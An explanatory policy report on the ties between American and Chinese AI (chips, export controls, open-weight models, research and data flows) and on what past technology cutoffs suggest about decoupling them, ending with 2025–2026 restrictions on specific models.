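# Decoupling American and Chinese AI: what happens if research platforms, models and algorithms are cut off

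## What connects American and Chinese AI?

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, partly from each other's work. Chinese developers train models on chips that American firms design, while American firms run customer service and coding tools on models that Chinese firms give away. Researchers in both countries read the same papers and post code to the same websites. But the two governments treat each other as rivals and have begun to restrict what can pass between their countries.

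Decoupling means deliberately cutting these ties, in whole or in part. Full separation would leave two closed systems, each with its own chips, models and scientific literature. Selective restriction blocks particular items, such as the fastest chips or one company's products, and allows the rest. Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, writing for the Internet Governance Project in April 2025, thought full separation would be costly and complex because supply chains often lead back to China. For instance, Samsung assembles phones in Vietnam but still buys capacitors from Chinese suppliers.

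The same paper divides technological decoupling into declining collaboration, declining dependence and diverging technical paths. One can happen without the others. Joint research projects have declined in recent years, while American use of Chinese models has risen sharply.

Through most of the ties, each country also learns about the other's AI. An American engineer who runs a Chinese model finds out what it can do, and a Chinese researcher who reads an American paper learns what American researchers are working on. So a government that cuts a tie may lose some of its ability to judge what the rival's AI systems can do, who builds them and how they are used.

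### How the ties grew

In the late 1990s Microsoft opened Microsoft Research Asia, a computer science lab in Beijing, with Kai-Fu Lee as founding director. In an interview in *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said Bill Gates wanted Chinese talent and a secure place in the Chinese market. Americans at the time mostly expected trade to make China more like the United States, and thought Chinese technology was too far behind for a research lab to pose a problem. Within a few years *MIT Technology Review* called the lab the hottest computer science lab in the world. Its alumni became founders and technology chiefs at Chinese internet platforms and, later, Chinese AI companies.

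American officials were late to notice how strong China had become in AI and how dense its research ties with the United States were. Sheehan dates the change to 2017, when the Chinese government published a national AI plan and the Trump administration took office. Officials discovered both at about the same time and concluded that the ties had produced the strength. Sheehan calls this a knee-jerk reaction. He agrees that the Microsoft lab sped up China's early progress, but he gives much of the credit to China's own internet giants, which Americans had little part in building and which had the engineers, data and users that AI development needs. If he is right, cutting the ties would have slowed China less than those officials hoped.

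### Chips, and the rules that govern them

China depends on the United States most heavily for computing hardware. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors, and the American company Nvidia designs the ones most developers write software for. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public repository of AI models, observed in March that most models there are still optimised for Nvidia chips, though Chinese developers increasingly release models with explicit support for domestic ones. The dependence extends to chipmaking tools, since chip designers use software from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys, and the most advanced factories need lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company.

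Ngor Luong, an analyst at a commission that advises the US Congress on China, gives an idea of the resulting gap. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, compares the largest training runs of 2025 for which public data exist. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4. Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, roughly a thirtieth as many. Four American technology companies made at least $350 billion of capital investments that year, by one estimate, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. (Another estimate for China was $98 billion, so the ratio is uncertain even if its direction is not.)

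Export controls require permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or to share them with foreigners. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep many of the best AI chips, and the tools for making them, out of China.

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that no one may supply with controlled items without a licence. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025. The listing limits what Zhipu can obtain from American suppliers, but it does not in itself stop Americans from downloading models that Zhipu has published online.

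The United States also has weak points in hardware, though they are further from the processor. The Manchester researchers found that American robotics depends on Chinese manufacturing and supply chains, while China still relies on American work in basic machine learning. China announced sweeping export restrictions on rare earths in October 2025, before both governments agreed to a one-year truce on new controls.

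### Downloading a model and renting one

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer can publish the weights or keep them private.

A developer can keep a model "closed" by holding the weights on its own servers and letting customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). With API access, the developer can charge for each request, record what customers ask, refuse customers from a given country, or withdraw the model altogether.

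A developer can also release an open-weight model by publishing its weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then download the model, run it privately without sending requests to the developer, and train it further on their own material. The developer can put stricter terms on its next model but has no practical way to recall one it has already released. Most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense, since the standard definition requires a full account of the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with this account, so users can modify these models without knowing everything they were trained on.

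An American cloud company can download a Chinese model and sell API access to it, in which case the customer's data may never leave the United States.

The leading American developers mostly keep their best models closed, while most Chinese labs publish their models' weights. Chinese users therefore need an account to use an American frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time), and the developer can close that account. American users of Chinese models often have their own copy of the weights.

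### Chinese models in American products

Chinese open-weight models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

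Downloads are a crude measure of use. Automated software tests inflate the count by repeatedly fetching the same small model, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one download. Derivatives are somewhat better evidence of real use, because someone has adapted a model and published the result. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 had a Chinese parent model, up from 10% in November 2023.

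Estimates of the number of Qwen derivatives vary by source and counting method. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its summer report, which Constellation Research quoted in August, gave a figure of 151,448, or 2.6 times the figure for all of Meta's models. By the end of November the count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000. The lower figures are safer for comparisons over time.

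American companies adopt Chinese models mainly because they cost little and work well enough. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to Airbnb about its use of Qwen in customer service, and quoted the company's chief executive, Brian Chesky, calling the model "fast and cheap". Cursor, a popular American coding tool, has an agent based on Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The delivery company DoorDash came under the same congressional inquiry. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies between them used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Even the inquiry's leaders acknowledged in a July letter that such models can offer competitive abilities at lower cost (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*,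 2026).

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has a list price of $4.40 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic. Hugging Face's autumn report found that the best open models reached similar scores to closed models on some tests two to five months later. Mozilla used other measures and estimated a lag of about four months. A lag of that length hardly matters for a chatbot that rebooks holidays.

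Nobody seems to have a good count of how many American companies use Chinese models. In July 2026, the Office of Senator Tom Cotton repeated an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on them, but the figure was second-hand and deserves caution. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee found that the models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

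Usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many different models, show a similar pattern. In one week of August 2026, its users ran 34.25 trillion tokens through Chinese models and 9.17 trillion through American ones, the state-owned newspaper Global Times reported in *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). That ratio of nearly four to one applies only to OpenRouter, which suits people looking for low prices. A large company with a contract for an American model has little reason to use it, and usage under that contract would not appear in these figures.

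American model builders also rely on Chinese work. Between January and July 2026, most American open models above 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) started from a Chinese model, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. This somewhat overstates the reliance, because the count includes models that had only been compressed, converted to another format or tuned to a particular chip. The American chipmaker AMD uploaded many of these. Nvidia and the startup Thinking Machines Lab did release large original models.

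Chinese developers borrowed from American models first. When the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American observers with its R1 model in January 2025, it also released smaller versions with R1's reasoning ability. Luong lists Meta's Llama 3 among the architectures they were built on. Llama was then still near its peak as the default starting point for open development.

### Repositories, papers and data

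Chinese models reach the world largely through Hugging Face, a platform based in New York that held more than 3 million public models in late 2026. Its users downloaded Qwen models about 2.045 billion times from January to mid-August 2026, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from China's trade promotion council. Alibaba's total across all platforms was a little over 3 billion, so Hugging Face probably accounts for more than half. China has its own platform, ModelScope, but Chinese developers still need Hugging Face to reach foreign users. They also rely on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, for code.

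Papers circulate even more freely. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and many post a preprint (a version that has not yet been peer reviewed) on the server arXiv months earlier. Anyone with the skills, data and computing power can then try to reproduce the result. Sheehan's point to American policymakers was that Chinese researchers could go on reading everything even if joint projects ended. In the same interview, Welch and Schneider raised the worry that companies would stop publishing once the results were worth billions, and the leading American labs have indeed become more secretive about how they build their best models.

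In early 2023, Sheehan ranked the United States and China first and second, both in total AI papers and in elite ones. They also collaborated with each other nearly five times as much as the next pair of countries did. In March 2026, large Chinese technology companies made up most of the top organisations on Hugging Face's list of papers that users vote for. ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, was especially prominent. These votes measure attention rather than quality or share of output. Chinese work has also influenced American practice. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large "mixture-of-experts" designs among open models. These designs save computation by activating only part of the model for each token, and they are now standard at the frontier.

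The two sides disagree most about what is happening at the data layer. The House committees found that American firms help to supply data for training Chinese models. They also accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American frontier models and train on them. Training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities is called distillation, and companies commonly do it with their own models too. The committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation. Luong puts more weight on state support and on Chinese engineering under a chip shortage. Both explanations could be true, and how much each contributes matters a good deal for predicting what closing American models to China would achieve.

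Luong also thinks America may come to lack the data that Chinese manufacturers get from putting AI into factories, logistics and robots. Each deployment produces records of the physical world that nobody can collect from the internet.

### People and consumer apps

Chinese-born researchers work throughout American AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that half or more of America's AI "runs on Chinese brains", a remark repeated in Caixin's *AI Keeps China, U.S. From Decoupling Despite Trade Tensions, Insiders Say* (2025). Huang has reason to stress the connection because he wants to sell chips to China, so his figure is not a reliable estimate. But China was the second-biggest source of international students in the United States in the 2024–25 academic year. American labs depend on Chinese-born talent, and China has depended on American universities and companies to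 train some of its best engineers.

Most of the consumer apps that connect the two countries are Chinese. Americans use TikTok and shop on Shein, and many tried DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025. Georgia's public university system then added the chatbot to a list of prohibited applications that already included TikTok and WeChat. China's internet controls block most large American consumer services, and the leading American AI companies do not offer their chatbots there.

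### How unequal the dependence is

China depends on a few American companies for chip designs and the software used to make them, so the US government can interrupt the supply by regulating those companies. China cannot easily replace these suppliers, because domestic production needs factories and equipment that take years to develop. Chinese labs have responded by using computation more efficiently, which has kept them close behind the frontier, though they are still short of computing power.

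The American dependence on Chinese models is looser. A company that had to give up Qwen could switch to a closed American model, usually at a higher price, or to an open one such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B or Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Lambert and Brand found that both open models have had far more downloads than is typical for their size. The House committees are more concerned, and compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that small American carriers bought because it was affordable. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The comparison is imperfect because replacing software doesn't require physical work on cell towers, but Chinese models are harder to locate than network equipment. To find out how just three companies were using them, the committees had to request documents, company briefings and internal evaluation records in an inquiry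 that took seven months.

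## What happened when technology ties were cut in the past?

Governments and scientists have cut ties like these before, and five cases are relevant to AI, from a boycott among scientists a century ago to the cutoff of Huawei. They differ in who cut ties, what still got through, and how badly the excluded side needed what it lost.

### The boycott of German and Austrian science

Before 1914, scientists across Europe and America read each other's journals, especially German ones. German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. World War I split the scientific world into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp of Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium. After the war, Allied scientists retaliated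 by using a new International Research Council to keep Germans and Austrians out of scientific associations and many international conferences until June 1926.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the break in scientific ties during and after the First World War to estimate how much scientists depend on foreign research. They measured delivery delays from the stamps Harvard's librarians put on each journal issue when it arrived. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 days in the early 1920s. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 but none in 1920 or 1924, because the organisers did not invite any.

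For their main analysis, the economists combined a census of the world's university professors with papers from 160 leading journals. After 1914, citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. The absolute fall was smaller, because authors were also citing more home research in those years. The yearly estimates imply that enemy research went from roughly 26% of recent citations before the war to roughly 7% at the low point around 1919. Citations probably fell because scientists hadn't seen the new work. If they had simply refused to credit the enemy, citations to the enemy's pre-war papers should have dropped just as sharply, and they did not.

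The second half of the study is about output. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to top research went to the Central camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so a gap that opened between them after 1914 probably came from the loss of German research. In simplified form, the economists estimated:

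papers per year = β × (pre-war reliance on the enemy's top research × after 1914) + scientist effect + year effect + controls

The scientist effect removes lasting differences between individuals, and the year effect removes anything that affected everyone at once. The estimate of β was negative, which implies that American biochemists published about 0.15 fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had moved in line with the biologists', a reduction of about a third. The decline was about twice as large for scientists who lost access to the most-cited 1% of papers as for those who lost access to the top 3% or 5%. Scientists in the affected fields also produced less work that led to Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

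The result held when the economists left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they controlled for war deaths. But scientists who relied on research from friendly foreign countries also lost output, about half as much, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant at the 5% level in the main analysis. The war may therefore explain part of the effect. Comparing fields also cannot show the total loss to science.

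The American biochemists belonged to the camp that imposed the boycott, so the policy clearly harmed the side that adopted it. German-speaking science did not collapse. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger did their founding work on quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926, as the boycott was ending, and Heisenberg soon held a joint post in neutral Copenhagen. But research in the two camps did become less alike. Iaria and colleagues found that the similarity between their paper titles dropped during the war, began to recover in the 1920s and did not return to its pre-war level until 1930.

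AI research also depends on quick access to a small number of outstanding results, but preprints now reach Beijing in seconds. Developers would have to stop publishing to reproduce a delay of 500 days, and the leading American labs have partly done so for commercial reasons.

### CoCom and the Soviet copies of IBM

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body with no founding treaty. By the 1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications and included advanced computers. Time magazine reported that Washington refused to license the sale of a Control Data Cyber 76 computer to Moscow, though President Carter had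 at first favoured it. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency used an earlier model from the same company to decipher intercepted messages and interpret satellite data.

Soviet institutes had designed capable computers, but each favoured its own design. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. The Soviet economic plan for 1966 called for a similar family, named Ryad ("row"). V. K. Levin, who led the pilot design, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that in January 1967 an official commission decided to have engineers reproduce a foreign design exactly, so that Soviet users could use software already written for it. Nobody in the country was seriously trying to develop comparable system software. That year the leadership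 also approved imports of foreign computers, which Cappiello, in a University of Maryland thesis, describes as already far superior to Soviet ones.

The Soviet Union did not make its final choice of IBM until the end of 1969. British and German manufacturers had offered cheaper licences, but the Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency in time. IBM's designs were also much better documented. Translated IBM manuals were on sale in ordinary Soviet bookshops, so the embargo restricted access to the machines far more than knowledge of how they worked.

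Even so, copying was slow. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), since declassified, describes the difficulties. Soviet chips differed from IBM's, which made the lowest layer of IBM's software practically useless, so engineers had to write their own. Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to create them. Some computer operators needed English dictionaries to do their jobs. Relying on Western engineering literature also caused problems. Designers used twelve-layer circuit boards in the large ES-1050, though American designers typically used no more than four layers for similar boards, and some of these machines reportedly stood idle for long periods.

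The CIA put the Soviet bloc about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It expected the lag to grow, with the bloc using machines in the late 1980s comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. In *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a US National Academies panel estimated a gap of five to ten years for most types of dual-use technology, and thought that dependence on outdated Western equipment might be widening it, particularly in computing. Someone who copies a machine already on the market starts several years late, and its maker has a successor out by the time the copy works.

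Levin defends the Soviet Union's choice to copy IBM, arguing that the European manufacturers fell further behind IBM in later years. The CIA's account suggests that the embargo was only part of the problem, because poor supply, weak maintenance and an underdeveloped chip industry would have held Soviet computing back anyway.

Soviet documents obtained by French intelligence give some idea of the embargo's effect. About 70% of the Western items that Soviet agencies sought and acquired were under some form of export control, so controls often failed. But the agencies met only about a third of their requirements each year, and Western intelligence estimated that they paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology they bought illegally. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of the same National Academies report, concluded that controls made acquisition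 slower and more expensive but seldom stopped it altogether.

The controls also harmed the West. The panel's consultant, Finan, estimated that they cost the American economy $9.3 billion in lost sales and 188,000 jobs in 1985, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who oversaw the controls, denounced the report and its authors. The panel also warned of an "increasingly corrosive effect" on relations with allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Much of the burden fell on trade between friendly nations, as 90% of licence applications were for exports to non-communist countries.

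The copying of IBM's designs probably made Soviet computing easier for American analysts to judge. They knew IBM's machines in detail and could compare a Ryad computer's instructions, memory and speed with them. Analysts lose that basis for comparison when a rival is forced to invent its own designs.

Of the five cases, this one most resembles the American restrictions on AI chips since 2022. Both involve physical goods that are hard to make and come mostly from American or allied companies. China today is in a better position than the Soviet Union was, with competitive private companies, a huge domestic market and long experience of mass-producing electronics.

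### The Wolf Amendment and China's space station

The Wolf Amendment, which the US Congress passed as part of a spending bill in 2011, bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral projects with Chinese organisations or on hosting official Chinese visitors. Representative Frank Wolf, after whom it is named, objected to China's human rights record, and Congress also worried about technology leaking. The agencies can get an exception by certifying that an activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology, and the FBI now reviews these certifications. NASA staff may also meet Chinese officials at multilateral events. The law doesn't cover other parts of the government, and the US military still warns China about possible collisions in orbit.

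China had expressed interest in joining the International Space Station in 2007. It launched two small laboratories, Tiangong-1 in 2011 and Tiangong-2 in 2016, followed by the first part of a permanent station in 2021. Several writers, including Hung in *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?*, have asked whether the ban led China to build its own stations.

*Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) has the best exchange on how exclusion affected China's space station programme. Dan Hart, a former space executive, argues that it strengthened China's resolve to build a competing station. Dean Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy, replies that a station had been part of China's plans for human spaceflight since 1992. An essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank, goes further than Hart, suggesting that China began developing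 its own station because it could not contribute to the international one. The amendment is unlikely to have been the reason, because Tiangong-1, China's first space laboratory, flew in the year the amendment passed, and engineers must have started on it well before. China was already outside the international station by then, and that wider exclusion may have added some urgency, but the programme would very probably have gone ahead anyway.

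*Wolf Amendment Can't Curb China's Space Feats* (2024), from the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, credits China's space achievements to its policy of self-reliance and adds a navigation system and a Mars rover to the list. Hart and Cheng don't think the amendment slowed China down either.

The harm to NASA is easier to trace. Physics Today's *Ban on US–China space-program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* (2013) reported that NASA had barred Chinese scientists from a conference on planets around other stars, then reversed the decision and called it a misunderstanding. American researchers who wanted to study Chinese Moon samples had to wait for NASA to certify that receiving them posed no security risk. According to The Space Review, the amendment has discouraged nearly all cooperation, even where the law would allow it, and American Dragon and Chinese Shenzhou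 spacecraft have incompatible docking mechanisms, which would make it harder for either country to rescue the other's crew.

Supporters of repeal believe joint work would help NASA understand China's intentions and capabilities. Cheng doubts this, because China's government hides basic facts about its space programme, including the total budget, and the military runs most of the facilities. If Cheng is right, the United States lost little insight because of the amendment, since China had not been sharing much. Many Chinese AI companies, by contrast, publish papers and model weights that foreigners can test, so the United States has more to lose if those ties break.

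### The separate Chinese internet

China did most of the excluding on the consumer internet. Its government blocked YouTube, Facebook and Twitter in 2009. Google had opened a Chinese search engine in 2006 and accepted censorship as a condition of entry. After a hacking attack that it traced to China, Google announced in January 2010 that it would stop censoring its results, and in March it redirected Chinese users to its Hong Kong site. China later blocked Google's services altogether.

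American companies lost a very large market and could do little in response except grow elsewhere. Chinese companies filled the gap with search engines, social networks and shopping services that could expand without American competition. This protection only partly explains their success, since the Chinese search company Baidu was already ahead when Google left. According to VoxChina's *Panda Games*, Google's share of Chinese searches had reached one third in 2009, while Baidu held 63% in January 2010.

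Matt Sheehan credits these internet giants with much of China's later strength in AI. Some went on to compete abroad, including ByteDance, which started behind these barriers in 2012.

Losing access to Google hurt China's own inventors. The search engine had helped them find foreign papers, patents and technical discussions that they might not have known to look for. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* found a large and lasting fall in the amount and quality of innovation at Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge. These firms also cited fewer foreign patents afterwards. In *Shadow of the great firewall*, Zheng and Wang compared individual inventors in China with similar ones in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After Google was blocked, inventors in China drew on less distant ideas, and their inventions were worth less.

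The same separation therefore strengthened China's internet companies and hurt many Chinese inventors. Whether China gained overall depends on how one weighs the two effects, and nobody has produced a convincing estimate of the total. In consumer AI, domestic chatbots have similarly taken the place of American ones. For research, the closest equivalent would be losing the sites where people discover new work, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, even if every file remained available somewhere.

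### ZTE, Huawei and HarmonyOS

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American firms for seven years from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment with around 75,000 employees. ZTE had admitted to illegally shipping American technology to Iran, and the department found that it had broken the terms of its settlement. The company depended on American chips and software, and within a month it announced that it had stopped its main operations. The Trump administration lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. The ban had nearly destroyed ZTE, and Chinese executives and officials could see which other companies were vulnerable to a similar one.

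Huawei was larger and better prepared. In May 2019 the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, and Google stopped providing its apps and services for new Huawei phones. This made little difference inside China, where the government had already blocked those services. Elsewhere, customers expected Google Maps, YouTube and Google's app store, and Huawei's phone sales fell heavily. The earlier separation of the internet had therefore left the United States with less leverage in 2019.

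Google could not withhold the core of Android, its phone operating system, because that core is open-source software that anyone may use and change. Huawei announced its own system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and brought it to phones in 2021, but early phone versions still used Android code and ran Android apps. Huawei released the first version that did neither in October 2024. Replacing Android took Huawei more than five years, even though it had tens of thousands of software engineers and could start from Android's free code.

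Losing access to hardware hurt Huawei more. In 2020 the United States extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying it that September. Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, so that the brand could buy parts again. According to Huawei's annual reports, revenue fell from about 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, partly because of that sale. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which surprised many people in Washington. By 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan. Huawei also designs AI chips and is now one of the main Chinese alternatives to Nvidia.

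When the United States cut off Huawei, American suppliers lost sales to a company that had been buying about $11 billion of goods a year from them, and Google lost the users of Huawei's phones abroad. A longer-term disadvantage is that American companies now face a competitor with its own chips, operating system and app store, none of which they can cut off.

The Huawei case is probably the most informative of the five for AI. It involves the same two countries and some of the same companies, and it shows the difference between withdrawing a service, withdrawing a component and trying to withdraw open code.

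### Delay, a new competitor, or both

| Case | What the cut blocked | How the excluded side responded | Cost to the side that cut | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific boycott, 1914–1926 | Journals, conferences | Carried on with its own research, partly through neutral countries | Less output in fields that relied on German work | Labs stop publishing |
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Computers, manufacturing equipment | Copied IBM, bought illegally, stayed years behind | Lost sales, friction with allies | Chip controls |
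| Wolf Amendment, since 2011 | Bilateral work with NASA | Continued with its own station | Lost joint science and contacts | Bans on joint research |
| Chinese internet, since 2009 | American platforms in China | Grew in other markets | Poorer access to foreign knowledge | Separate chatbots and code platforms |
| ZTE and Huawei, since 2018 | Chips, Google services | ZTE settled; Huawei built replacements | Lost sales, a more independent rival | Cutting off chips or API access |

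Soviet computing is the clearest example of a cutoff that delayed a country without producing a serious competitor. The Soviet bloc needed a whole industry of components, software and maintenance, which its factories could not supply. It also lacked a large group of demanding private customers to pay for better versions. On the Chinese internet, by contrast, strong competitors grew up behind a barrier that China's own government had built, and the country already had both the engineers and the customers.

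Huawei's exclusion first set the company back, then pushed it to develop its own technology. At the end of 2021, Huawei appeared to be in retreat. By late 2024, it had an independent operating system and domestic chips, though the chips were still behind the best that TSMC could make. An assessment of any technology restriction therefore depends heavily on when it is made. A few years of delay may be very valuable if the excluding side uses them well, but may matter little if the technology is most important ten years later.

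The ban seems not to have delayed China's space station, and it probably did not cause it either. Commentators often credit exclusion for a success that the rival had already planned. Supporters of an embargo could just as easily make the opposite error and claim the Soviet lag as their own success, although it had domestic causes. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the cut. The First World War study comes closest because it compares fields that were exposed to the loss with fields that were not, but it measures research output, which is weak evidence of whether a country can build a rival industry.

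The five cases follow a pattern, though they are too few to prove it. Exclusion caused the most delay when the blocked item was a physical product that took years to learn to make. It produced a competitor when the excluded side had a large market, skilled engineers and enough time. China has all three in AI, but its main weakness is in the kind of physical product that was hardest to replace in the past.

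Open-weight AI models differ from these precedents because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The Soviet bloc needed years to reproduce System/360 even with the manuals, and Huawei needed years to replace Google's services. A developer in either country can download an open-weight model in hours, and the copy works as well as the original. The developer still needs chips to run the model, and more chips to improve it.

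## What have the United States and China cut off so far?

The American government began with chips. In October 2022, the Commerce Department set one limit on how fast a chip could calculate and another on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. A chip needed an export licence only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its best chips that exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 of these chips.

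A year later the department dropped the data-exchange test and judged chips by their computing power, which ruled out the slower versions too. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, and put another 140 organisations on the Entity List. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025 but allowed them again in July. That December President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the stronger H200 if the government received a quarter of the revenue. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) still described China in October 2026 as blocked from the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines.

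Since January 2025 a Treasury rule has also barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations. By Luong's estimate, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was just above that threshold. The rule exempts publicly traded shares, so an American can still buy stock in Alibaba but cannot put venture capital into a start-up that trains models above the threshold.

In the same month, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control models themselves with its "AI diffusion" rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation. Since then the United States has had no general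 control on exporting model weights.

### American labs turn Chinese customers away

The leading American labs closed their services to China on their own initiative. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but Chinese developers found ways to use its API in their products. In June 2024 OpenAI told them it would block this traffic from 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered incentives to developers who switched to their models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said its service in China had not changed, so some business customers could keep using the same models by switching to Azure.

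Anthropic went further in September 2025. It already refused users in China, and it began refusing companies more than half owned by firms based there, wherever they operated, including the Singaporean and American subsidiaries of Chinese groups. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that the companies could use its models to train competing ones. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

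Resellers and proxy networks get around these closures by selling access to people whom the labs would refuse. The House committees' complaint about fraudulent accounts concerned this traffic. An ordinary Chinese software company probably lost more from the closures than a well-funded lab determined to collect a rival's outputs.

### DeepSeek's app and a bill for complete separation

DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of Apple's American app store in late January 2025. By the end of the month, the US Navy had told its personnel not to use it, NASA had blocked it, and Texas had become the first state to ban it from government devices. New York and Virginia followed in February. In March, Commerce Department bureaus told staff to keep it off government equipment.

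Officials objected to DeepSeek's app mainly because it sends users' data to servers in China. Their bans covered government devices and networks, so private citizens could still use it. American companies could also run DeepSeek's R1 model on their own servers without sending data to DeepSeek. Microsoft added R1 to its Azure catalogue the same week the Pentagon was trying to block the app.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a far more complete break on 29 January 2025, when he introduced S.321, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would have banned imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, and exports of American AI to China. It would also have barred Americans from investing in Chinese AI and from doing AI research in China or with a broad class of Chinese organisations. The import and export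 bans carried the criminal penalties of export control law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Read literally, the import ban could have applied to an American who downloaded DeepSeek's weights.

S.321 is the closest any American legislator has come to proposing full decoupling in AI. It went to a Senate committee, has not become law, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The American and Chinese governments have instead restricted particular items, often with exceptions.

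### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict AI models that people were already using. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5 to the general public and a related model, Mythos 5, to cybersecurity specialists. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered the company by letter to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

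The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip and equipment companies about specific Chinese customers, often before it published a wider rule. The letter to Anthropic named no customers, and Just Security called its breadth unprecedented.

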